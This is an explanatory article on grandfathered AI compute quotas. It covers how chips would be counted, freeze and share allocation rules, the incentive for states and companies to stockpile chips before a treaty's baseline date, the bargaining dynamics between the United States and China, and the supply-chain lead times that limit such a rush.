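# Chip stockpiling ahead of AI compute quotas based on existing holdings

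## What is a holdings-based AI quota?

A holdings-based AI quota is a limit on how much AI computing power a country or company may have, based on how much it already has. To create such quotas, negotiators would agree on a compute cap, a ceiling on all parties' combined AI computing power. They would pick a baseline date, count each party's chips on that day, and use that count (the party's baseline) to set its quota, meaning its share of the capped total. Economists call this method grandfathering, and governments have used it to allocate pollution permits and fishing rights.

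Most people who propose limits on AI computing power fear that companies are developing AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Chips are an obvious thing to limit because frontier systems need thousands of them and very few companies can make them. But if a party's quota depends on the chips it owns on a certain day, it has a reason to acquire more before then. How strong that reason is, and whether a treaty could remove it, depend on what inspectors count and how the count determines the quota.

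### What inspectors would count

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Engineers measure the speed of these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one piece of arithmetic. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. FLOP without the "per second" measures the total arithmetic in a training run. Both units appear in proposals to limit AI.

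A cluster is many AI chips linked so that they can work on one task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise definition for use in a treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under its draft treaty, chips belong to one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the owner has networked them to share workloads.

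Parties own different chips, so any count needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same computing performance. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a hardware limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which would allow an owner either 5 H100s or 16 A100s (an older Nvidia chip). An A100 therefore counts as a little under a third of an H100-equivalent.

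US export-control officials use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Multiplying by bit length means that a chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score either way, so its maker gains nothing by quoting the faster figure. An H100's TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, so dividing any chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its H100-equivalents.

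Neither unit accounts for memory, which also matters for AI work. Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than speed, but they add a separate memory limit to their definition of a large cluster. Under a quota, a country whose chips have plenty of memory but modest speed would do worse if holdings were counted in H100-equivalents than if they were counted in gigabytes.

### Which limits need national quotas

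Most published proposals would limit individual training runs or clusters, and neither kind of limit needs a national quota. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This threshold is the same in every country, and a run in one country doesn't reduce what others are allowed. They would also let anyone, in any country, keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) without monitoring, while larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. They estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster could not quickly exceed the training limit.

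*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds numerical thresholds in only four. The ceilings on training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four also prohibit activity above a certain processing speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (roughly 10,000 H100s) and the other at 10²⁰ FLOP/s (roughly 100,000). The comparison has no column for a country's total stock of chips.

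A cap on a total, by contrast, calls for quotas. If the world may hold at most 100 million H100-equivalents, somebody has to decide how many of them are American and how many Chinese. The same goes for a cap on all the training compute that developers use in a year, since one party's use leaves less for the rest. Negotiators could avoid the question by giving every state the same ceiling, but the United States seems unlikely to accept the same number as Luxembourg. They could also divide the total by population, auction it, or base each state's share on existing holdings.

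Country-level ceilings on compute have some precedent. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework capped compute exports to a middle group of "Tier 2" countries and required the largest US cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the US. The US government has since rescinded the framework, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. The framework was also an easier case than a treaty would be, because one government controlled the supply and set the ceilings on its own, and the country caps applied only to new shipments, not to chips that countries already had.

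### The freeze and the share rule

There are two basic ways to turn a count of chips into a quota. Under a freeze, each party may keep what it has:

quota = own holding on the baseline date

Under a share rule, negotiators fix the cap separately and each party gets the same fraction of it as it has of the world's chips:

quota = cap × own holding ÷ world holding

Take three imaginary countries that together own 100 million H100-equivalents. All figures in the table are in millions.

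| Country | Holding on the baseline date | Quota under a freeze | Quota under a share rule, cap of 50 | Quota under a share rule, cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |

Under the freeze, the cap is the sum of all the chips counted, so it rises if everyone arrives with more chips. Under the share rule, negotiators set the total, and the count determines only how it is divided. If they set it below the existing stock, everyone retires the same fraction of their chips. If they set it above, everyone may grow by the same factor. When the cap equals the world's existing holdings, the two rules give identical quotas. They still differ in what one extra chip is worth to its buyer, because under the share rule any quota the buyer gains comes out of everyone else's.

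A limit on growth can be a holdings-based quota. Suppose a treaty lets every country double its stock each year, starting from what it holds at signing. Each country's allowance is then twice its initial holding after one year and four times after two, so allowances stay proportional to initial holdings, as they would under a freeze. Negotiators could agree to this without discussing how to divide the world's compute, and the baseline date would matter just as much.

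### How current proposals divide compute

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement (Scher et al.) sets no national chip quotas in its rules on training, clusters, chip production and chip use. Owners keep their existing chips, but large clusters must be in monitored facilities. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must submit a register of its large clusters that lists the location, type and number of chips, and must then update it at least every 90 days. This register would make a good baseline for quotas, but the draft uses it only for monitoring.

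One clause comes closer to a cap by letting the agreement's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to a level that replaces ageing chips and allows "modest expansion for approved applications". The clause contains no formula for dividing up the new chips. If the council allowed little beyond replacement, and owners replaced their own chips as they wore out, the distribution of chips at signing would persist for years, much as it would under an explicit freeze.

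In *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, Thomas Larsen and five colleagues go further. They recommend a programme called Plan A, which they present as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The deal includes a cap-and-trade system, in which governments issue a limited number of tradable permits. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the clause, the participating countries limit the growth of their total robot and compute production to a factor of four a year, and the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe nations using compute cap-and-trade to limit growth to one doubling a year. The two rates probably measure different things, production in the review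 and the whole economy in the interview.

In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau describes governments auctioning the permits and paying the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Within a country, past holdings would not entitle a company to permits, because it would have to bid for them like any newcomer. The auction does not settle how many permits the United States and China each have to sell. Buteau calls this the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no natural split. The passage is about robots, where Buteau takes China to be ahead. It argues that a per-person limit would cut into China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country has at the time. With chips, the positions would presumably be reversed.

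AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the same team's previous scenario, projected a worldwide stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Plan A's cap for the United States alone is fifty times that. A plain freeze could not produce a cap that large, so if existing holdings play any part in Plan A, it would have to be through a share rule or a growth multiplier.

Joel Christoph's proposal for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, is narrower. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and require developers to obtain permits. The number of permits a developer needs would depend on the results of independent safety evaluations. Christoph expects auctions to raise revenue, which could pay for audits and infrastructure in poorer countries. The proposal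 includes no baseline date and no free allocation to companies that already own chips.

The most similar proposal to grandfathering is in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), an academic paper on energy use. It proposes tradable allowances for AI companies and proves, within its model, that rational companies use fewer FLOP under such a system than they would outside it. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, a company's free allowance equals its FLOP output, times an industry benchmark for watts per FLOP, times a factor specific to the company. Companies that compute more get larger allowances, but the formula is based on work done rather than chips owned, and it applies to companies rather than states.

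None of these provisions bases a quota on the chips a party holds on a set date. Such a rule is worth studying because two of the proposals leave room for it. Plan A needs a split between countries, and the MIRI draft would produce the data for one.

### Who holds AI compute now

The most widely used figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China, leaving about 10% for all other countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but it cites Epoch AI for this figure, so it adds little confirmation to the first.

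Under the share rule, these shares and Plan A's American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents imply a world cap of about 6.7 billion and a Chinese quota of 1 billion. Some countries would get almost no quota, however large the world cap, because they have almost no chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy found no major publicly known AI cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

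The percentages are rough. The dataset behind them covers only clusters that researchers could identify, so it understates the compute of any government that keeps its clusters secret. The percentages are also old. The *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. If that was roughly right, about two-thirds of the AI compute in existence in October 2026 was added after the May 2025 count.

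A holdings-based quota also has to define what it means to hold a chip. "On American soil" describes location, but a cluster in one country may belong to a company from another. A chip's owner and user often differ too, because AI developers rent much of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. AI 2027's forecasters expected the largest two or three developers to have a 15–20% share by the end of 2027. These estimates measure use, and shares by ownership would be quite different. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy write that the Amazon–Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to contain more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres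 combined. A quota for companies would have to specify whether those chips count towards the cloud provider's holdings or the developer's.

### Why negotiators might choose existing holdings

The political argument for a holdings-based quota is that the parties with the most chips have the most power to block a deal, and they would give up the least under this rule. Under a freeze, nobody would give up any chips. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their own proposed agreement. A holdings-based quota would at least preserve the lead in hardware, which might decide whether the US Senate approves the deal.

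The practical argument for basing quotas on holdings is that inspectors can check the figures. Cloud providers already track usage to the GPU-hour, as Christoph points out, and Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists an international registry of AI chips as a policy option. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. That leaves some room for parties to overstate or hide what they have. A chip count is still much easier to verify than a claim about future needs, but it is no easier to verify than a census, so this argument alone does not favour holdings over population.

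The case for a holdings-based quota therefore has to rest mainly on the political argument, which is more persuasive in Washington than in Beijing. Under the MIRI draft's voting rules, the United States and China would each have a veto. On the 2025 figures, China would have to accept a fifth of the American allowance for as long as the agreement lasted, while its own chip industry is growing. China could refuse the rule, or it could agree in principle, hold out for a later baseline date, and buy and make chips in the meantime.

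## How much would an extra chip be worth before the baseline date?

A country that expects a holdings-based quota may not rush to buy chips, because they are expensive and the treaty may never happen. The extra quota it would get from a purchase also depends on the quota rule and on how many chips it already has. Simple algebra shows when buying is worthwhile and for which countries.

### How much quota one chip earns

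Under a freeze, one more chip on the baseline date adds one unit of quota.

The share rule is less obvious, because an extra chip also enlarges the world stock and so slightly reduces the quota that every existing chip earns. The buyer suffers from this too, in proportion to the chips it already owns. Let C be the cap, H the world's stock and s the buyer's share of that stock. If nobody else changes their holdings, one more chip adds

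(C/H) × (1 − s)

units of quota. This is the derivative of the share rule, C × h/H, with respect to the buyer's own holding h.

Suppose the cap equals the existing stock, so that C/H is 1. A country with 15% of the world's chips gains 0.85 units of quota for each chip it adds, while a country with 75% gains 0.25. Because the cap is fixed, the smaller country's gain reduces other countries' quotas, and the country with 75% loses 0.75 units of the 0.85. The largest holder therefore gains the least from buying chips and loses the most when others buy them.

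This holds only while purchases add to the world's stock. If factories are already selling every chip they can make, a buyer can get one more only by outbidding somebody else. H then stays the same and the gain is C/H whatever the buyer's share, so a country with 75% of the world's chips gains as much quota from one more chip as a country with 15%.

### When buying pays

The buyer's expected net gain from one chip under the share rule is

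p × r × (C/H)(1 − s) − (c − u)

Here p is the chance that the quota arrives and the chip counts towards it. The permit value r is what the right to hold or use one more chip under the cap is worth to its owner. The chip costs c and is worth u apart from the quota, including the work it does and its resale price. The difference c − u is the loss the buyer accepts on the hardware to get the quota. For a freeze, (C/H)(1 − s) becomes 1.

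In an invented example, a chip costs $40,000 and is worth $30,000 to its buyer without a quota, so the buyer would lose $10,000. The permit value is $50,000, and the cap equals the world's stock of chips. The chip price is realistic, since Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100-equivalents at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. There is no similar evidence for the permit value, because nobody has ever traded a permit to hold an AI chip.

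For a country with 15% of the world's chips, the extra quota is worth 0.85 × $50,000 = $42,500. Subtracting the $10,000 loss leaves a net gain of $32,500 if the quota is certain. If it is uncertain, buying is profitable only when the probability of the quota, p, exceeds 10,000 ÷ 42,500, or about 0.235.

| Rule and buyer | Quota per extra chip | Net gain if the quota is certain | Chance of a quota at which buying breaks even |
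|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, any buyer | 1.00 | $40,000 | 0.20 |
| Share rule, buyer with 10% | 0.90 | $35,000 | 0.22 |
| Share rule, buyer with 15% | 0.85 | $32,500 | 0.235 |
| Share rule, buyer with 75% | 0.25 | $2,500 | 0.80 |

The 75% and 15% shares are close to Epoch AI's 2025 figures for the United States and China, but the gap may be much wider. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while Epoch AI's figures imply five times. If the rest of the world still has 10%, a ratio of 16 gives the United States about 85% and China just over 5%. An extra American chip would then earn quota worth about $7,650, less than the $10,000 loss. The United States would not buy extra chips to gain quota even if quotas were certain to come, while China would buy them if the chance of quotas were above about 0.21.

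The chance p is smaller than the chance of a treaty, because the treaty must also contain a quota based on holdings and set a baseline date after the purchase. Someone who gives a compute cap a 30% chance, a holdings rule a 50% chance if there is a cap, and a late enough baseline date an 80% chance if there is such a rule should set p at 0.12. At that value, nobody in the table should buy. The 30% chance of a cap may itself be too high at present. Washington and Beijing both said no when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow the pace of frontier development, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

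But c − u varies between chips. A company that already plans to buy chips next spring can order them now and lose only some interest and any price drop in the meantime. If that comes to $3,000, the break-even chance for the country with 15% drops from 0.235 to 0.07, and buying early is worthwhile even at a p of 0.12. Keeping an old chip plugged in past its normal retirement could cost even less. A weak expectation of a quota might therefore lead companies to order chips earlier and retire them later, long before anyone bought chips they had no use for.

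A treaty could also reduce u. A chip without a permit cannot legally run, so if countries end up with more chips than permits, the surplus chips lose much of their value. Suppose the $40,000 chip is worth $30,000 without a treaty but only $10,000 with one. The country with 15% then gains $12,500 if there is a treaty and loses $10,000 if there isn't, so the chance of a treaty it needs to break even rises to 0.44.

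### Whose permits are worth more

So far r has been the same for every country. This is reasonable if countries can trade permits, since trade would give permits a single price. But the United States and China might refuse to sell each other permits, in which case each country's r would depend on what it could do with one more chip.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in AI capability takes a multiple of the previous amount of compute, so a large holder that gives up a big share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect. If what matters is the percentage by which a country's compute grows, one extra permit is worth five times as much to a country with 15 million as to a country with 75 million. The smaller country also gains 3.4 times as much quota per chip (0.85 against 0.25), so its incentive to buy is 17 times as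 strong (5 × 3.4). This is probably an upper estimate, since some uses of AI, such as serving customers, need compute in proportion to the number of users.

The value of an extra chip also includes the permits it brings over the whole life of the treaty. If quotas double each year, one extra chip at the start entitles its owner to eight permits after three years. Each of those permits may be worth less than the original, because the cap is looser and chips are cheaper by then. Still, a buyer who counts only one year's use of one permit would badly underestimate what the chip earns.

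### What happens when rivals respond

The formula treats everyone else's holdings as fixed. The table, with all figures in millions, shows an example in which they change. Three countries start with 75, 15 and 10 million chips under a share rule with a cap of 100 million. The middle country buys 15 million more before the baseline date. The large country notices and doubles its own stock, while the small country buys nothing.

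| | Large country's quota | Middle country's quota | Small country's quota | World stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any purchases | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| After the middle country adds 15 | 65.2 | 26.1 | 8.7 | 115 |
| After the large country adds 75 | 78.9 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 190 |

At first the middle country gains 11.1 million units of quota, worth about $550 billion at the invented permit value, and loses $150 billion on the hardware. Each extra chip adds less quota, from 0.85 of a unit for the first to 0.64 for the last, because the country's own share is growing. After the large country responds, the middle country's quota is only 0.8 million units above where it started, and it has still lost the $150 billion.

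The small country has lost almost half its quota without doing anything. Together the two buyers have lost $900 billion on hardware to take permits worth about $237 billion from the small country. The world now has 190 million chips but permits to run only 100 million.

The large country would not double its holdings for the money alone. Once the middle country has 30 million chips, the large country does best on these numbers by adding about 26 million, because the next chip after that earns less than the $10,000 it loses. Doubling would make sense only if the large country had another motive, such as restoring its old lead over the middle country.

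Economists call this kind of rivalry a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used the model to study lobbying. Several rivals spend money to win shares of a fixed prize, and each rival's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. Let V be the value of the prize, x one rival's spending and X the total. Each rival keeps spending until one more dollar wins back exactly one dollar:

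V × (X − x) ÷ X² = 1

With n equal rivals, X is n times x, and the equation gives X = V × (n − 1)/n. Two rivals together spend half of the prize's value, three spend two-thirds, and ten spend 90%. Because the rivals spend equal amounts, each ends up with the same share as if none had spent anything.

In the chip example, the prize is 100 million permits worth $5 trillion, and spending is the $10,000 lost on each chip. Three equal rivals would spend two-thirds of the prize, or $3.3 trillion, which corresponds to a world stock of 333 million chips, 111 million each. The countries start with unequal stocks, but they face the same prices and none starts above 111 million, so each buys until it holds that many. The large country buys 36 million, the middle one 96 million and the small one 101 million, and each receives a third of the quota. The large country therefore loses its lead in hardware,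 which was the political reason for choosing the rule.

That result assumes that the quota is certain to happen and that countries can buy unlimited chips at a constant price. Real factories could not more than triple the world's stock in a year, and the *Compute Forecast* expected it to grow by a factor of only 2.25. The result also assumes that surplus chips keep their value. If they are worth $10,000 instead of $30,000, the large country buys nothing, the other two stop buying once they hold about 28 million each, and the quotas come out at roughly 57, 21 and 21 million. The race is much smaller, but the large country still loses about a quarter of its quota.

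Under a freeze, stockpiling raises the total cap instead of redistributing a fixed one. If the large and middle countries double their stocks, the cap rises from 100 million to 190 million. This may limit the rush somewhat, because a looser cap makes each permit less valuable, so a country that expects everyone to stock up should expect permits to be worth little. But by that point the treaty would hardly restrain anyone.

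### Companies buy the chips, but states get the quotas

The calculations above treat a country as a single buyer. In practice, companies buy most AI chips, and they will care about a national quota only if they expect to receive some of it.

Under the arrangement Buteau describes for Plan A, governments auction the permits. A company that bought an extra chip before the baseline date would lose $10,000 on it and then have to bid for permits against everyone else, so it has no reason to stockpile unless the government covers the loss. A $10,000 subsidy would earn China, which has 15% of the world's chips, quota worth $42,500, which is a good investment if a treaty looks likely. The same subsidy would earn the United States, which has 75%, quota worth $12,500.

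If each government instead divides its quota among companies according to their holdings, companies have a much stronger incentive to stockpile than the state does. An American company with 10% of the world's chips would gain 0.90 of a unit from one more chip, 0.25 from foreigners and 0.65 from other American companies. The US government would gain only the 0.25, but the company has no reason to care about its competitors' losses. American companies might therefore race to stockpile even if their government saw no point in it. Fixing each country's quota in advance would not solve this. With a national quota and a national stock of 75 million each, the same company would still gain 0.87 of a unit per chip, all from other American companies.

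A government can also discourage its companies from buying chips. In January 2026, the Trump administration lifted the ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers, subject to a 25% export tax. According to a commentary in The Washington Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later testified that no sales had gone through and that China's own policy was an obstacle. If Beijing had expected a quota based on holdings and cared about little else, it would have encouraged those purchases. Presumably it cared more about protecting its own chipmakers, or thought a quota was unlikely. Chinese-made chips would also count towards a baseline, so building up domestic factories could both support those chipmakers and raise the baseline, though more slowly than imports would.

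The share rule would also give the US government a new reason to restrict sales. When supply is short, a chip that goes to a Chinese buyer instead of an American one moves C/H units of quota from the United States to China. With the numbers above, that is one permit worth $50,000, while a 25% tax on a $40,000 chip would bring in only $10,000.

If the treaty counts chips by location, governments have a cheaper option than buying more. They can raise their baselines by using tax breaks or cheap electricity to persuade foreign companies to put clusters on their territory. This would move chips between countries without adding to the world's stock.

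### What economists have found about allocations that people can foresee

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a related problem in an enterprise whose planners use its current performance to help set its future targets. Good results bring a reward now but a harder target later, so managers have a reason to hold back. A holdings-based quota instead gives parties a reason to acquire more chips than they otherwise would, because a larger stock today brings a larger entitlement later. A compute treaty could still give parties a reason to hold back if duties grew with holdings. A country that had to pay inspection fees for every chip, or retire a higher percentage of a larger stock, might delay its purchases until after the count.

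*On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Lange and Böhringer, 2003) uses a two-period model of pollution permits. Companies in the first period know that their decisions may affect how many allowances they receive in the second. If the allowance price is set outside the system, as it is for a small scheme linked to a large market, the most efficient rule does not depend on anything a company did in the first period. In a closed system, where the cap determines the price, the efficient rule can give companies allowances in proportion to their first-period emissions, plus an amount that no company can influence.

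The second result seems to favour grandfathering. It holds because the number of allowances is already fixed, so total emissions cannot increase. If every company gets the same reward for emitting more, they all bid for more allowances, and the price rises until the reward no longer changes anyone's behaviour.

Rosendahl (2008), in *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating*, adds that the efficient outcome may be unattainable if the cost of cutting emissions rises too steeply. Rosendahl's earlier working paper, *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating*, reports simulations in which the allowance price was usually several times the cost of cutting one more tonne, unless the government auctioned a significant share of the allowances or gave them out in fixed amounts. A simple case shows why. Let a be the cost of cutting one more tonne,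 k the number of future allowances that each tonne emitted earns, and d the value today of a dollar in the next period. In a steady state, the allowance price P equals a + dkP, so P = a/(1 − dk). If d is 0.9, the price is ten times the cost of cutting when each tonne earns a full allowance, and about 1.8 times the cost when each tonne earns half an allowance.

Neither model gives much reason for reassurance about the months before a compute treaty, because both assume that a cap is already in force while companies build up their claims. Before the first baseline date there is no cap on chips, so extra demand can increase chip production as well as prices. The world could end up with more AI compute than if nobody had proposed a limit. The closed-system result is more relevant later, if the treaty recalculates quotas every few years from recent holdings or use.

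Economists call such recalculation updating, and most who have studied it are wary of it. Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005), in *Impact of the allowance allocation on prices and efficiency*, contrast American pollution programmes, most of which set allocations from one historical baseline for up to thirty years, with the European carbon market, which allocated for three years and then for five. They conclude from analytic models and a simulation that the possibility of a new baseline creates perverse incentives for both operation and investment. A country might similarly keep inefficient clusters running so that they count towards the next baseline. A treaty that fixes its baseline permanently would face this problem only once, but a permanent baseline is harder to negotiate, and negotiators who promise never to revisit it may not be believed.

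Harrison, Radov and Klevnas (2007), in *Allocation and Related Issues for Post-2012 Phases of the EU ETS*, say that expected revisions can make a cap harder to maintain. One possible principle of fairness they list is that an allocation should reward early action to cut emissions, or at least not penalise it. A holdings-based quota would penalise early action, since in the earlier example a country with 15% of the world's chips that held back out of concern about AI would forgo 0.85 units of quota for every chip it declined to buy.

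Allocating quotas by need instead of existing holdings would give countries a reason to exaggerate their need, which is hard to observe. If a council gives larger quotas to countries that seem short of compute, a country can make itself look short by buying permits it does not need. These purchases push the permit price above what the computing is worth, and the distortion grows if the council adjusts quotas often.

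### Holdings as bargaining power

A country might want more chips before negotiations even if the treaty contained no formula at all. In the standard model of bargaining, which John Nash developed, two parties split the gains from an agreement equally after each has received what it could get without one. Let V be the total value of the agreement, and let d₁ and d₂ be what the two parties would get if talks failed. The first party receives

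(V + d₁ − d₂)/2

A party gains 50 cents in a negotiated deal for every dollar it adds to its own fallback or takes away from its rival's. If having more chips strengthens a party's position when talks fail, they are worth buying before talks begin, even without a baseline date.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade. In Nash's terms, the threat lowers what China can expect if talks fail.

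Commentary from Chinese and China-focused sources fits the first half of that argument. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that the language of arms control could lock existing technological disparities into international rules. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium, says on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would sign, since governments have good reason to sound unyielding before talks. But a treaty that gives China 15 chips for every 75 American ones would be a very clear example of locking in a disparity.

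The value of an extra chip may depend heavily on whether the treaty fixes each country's share permanently. Suppose that the treaty starts from existing holdings but lets China's quota double each year while the American quota grows by half. A fivefold American lead would then disappear in under six years, and each extra chip China held on the baseline date would give it a less lasting advantage. China might accept such a deal, but the United States would have to be willing to give up its lead.

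People also disagree about how badly Washington needs China's agreement. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States in AI and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. ChinaTalk also expects that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate its own companies without a deal. If that is right, the American position without a deal is stronger than it looks, and China has less power to demand a larger quota.

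Threatening to restrict trade may still encourage the stockpiling that a quota would reward. A Chinese company that expects to lose access to American chips has a reason to buy them now, whatever it thinks of the treaty, and the Chinese government has a reason to let it. The Global Times commentary predicts a longer-term version of this response, in which constraints lead China to strengthen its own ability to innovate and Washington then treats the result as a new threat.

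## Could enough chips be bought and installed in time?

With a year's notice or less, a rush could add very little to the world's stock of AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, already can't meet demand, and the tools it would need to finish more AI chips take seven to nine months to arrive. Buyers could still outbid one another for chips. Ordinary growth would add far more chips in the meantime than a last-minute rush could.

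### From wafer to running cluster

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced wafers, and that wafer production happens about 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of these wafers. Phones, computers and other products used most of the rest, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

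New factories would take longer. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), TSMC has nearly 20 factory projects under way. It expects one in Tainan to start mass production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028. A factory TSMC decided to build today would almost certainly miss a baseline date two years away.

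Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, so they have almost nobody to outbid for more. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to estimates from the memory maker Micron that Epoch AI uses, though higher prices may explain part of the growth. Memory makers can convert some lines from ordinary memory to HBM. How fast they could do so in a rush is unclear, but a year seems more likely than six months.

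Packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on one base, is the step with the clearest limit. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its packaging method, was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives just over 106,000, while TrendForce (2026) cites an estimate of 120,000–140,000. TSMC already plans to roughly double its capacity in a year, with a target of 227,000 for 2027.

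Buyers want more than that. In June, TrendForce reported that CoWoS supply fell about 20% short of demand, a gap that investors expected to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. In July, TSMC's chief executive still described capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* that Nvidia alone has booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of the total. Based on figures from Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, TSMC would wait at least seven to nine months for any additional packaging tools it ordered today.

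Once the chips exist, putting them into servers and switching them on is fairly quick. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to do this in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year.

Data centres take much longer to build. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a large AI data centre takes 24 months from project approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. The fastest projects take less time. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

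The usual cause of delay is waiting for power. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid, take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. New American power plants wait a median of 30 months for approval to join the grid, then take almost three more years to start operating. Some companies avoid part of the wait by running gas turbines on site until a grid connection is ready.

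The table gives a rough judgement, based on these lead times, of whether a determined buyer could speed up each step.

| Step | Usual wait | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice | 24 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 16 weeks before shipment | Yes, by outbidding phone makers | Yes | Yes |
| HBM | At least 8 weeks before shipment | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably |
| Packaging | 7–9 months for tools, then 8 weeks to shipment | No | Slightly | Yes |
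| Servers | A few weeks to 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buildings | 22–42 months from approval | Only by filling existing space | Only sites already under way | In the US and the UAE |
| Power | 2–5 years for a large transformer | Rarely | With turbines on site | With turbines on site |

### How far ordinary growth moves the baseline

If the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor g each year, then m months of notice multiply it by

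g^(m/12)

The latest measured value of g is 2.6, the one-year growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This supports the first measurement, because a stock whose additions grow at a steady rate eventually grows at about that rate too. The stock grew faster in 2025, when it tripled.

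| Notice period | Growth in the stock at g = 2.6 | Growth in the stock at g = 3 | Share of the final stock that arrived during the notice period (g = 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6× | 1.7× | 38% |
| 12 months | 2.6× | 3× | 62% |
| 24 months | 6.8× | 9× | 85% |

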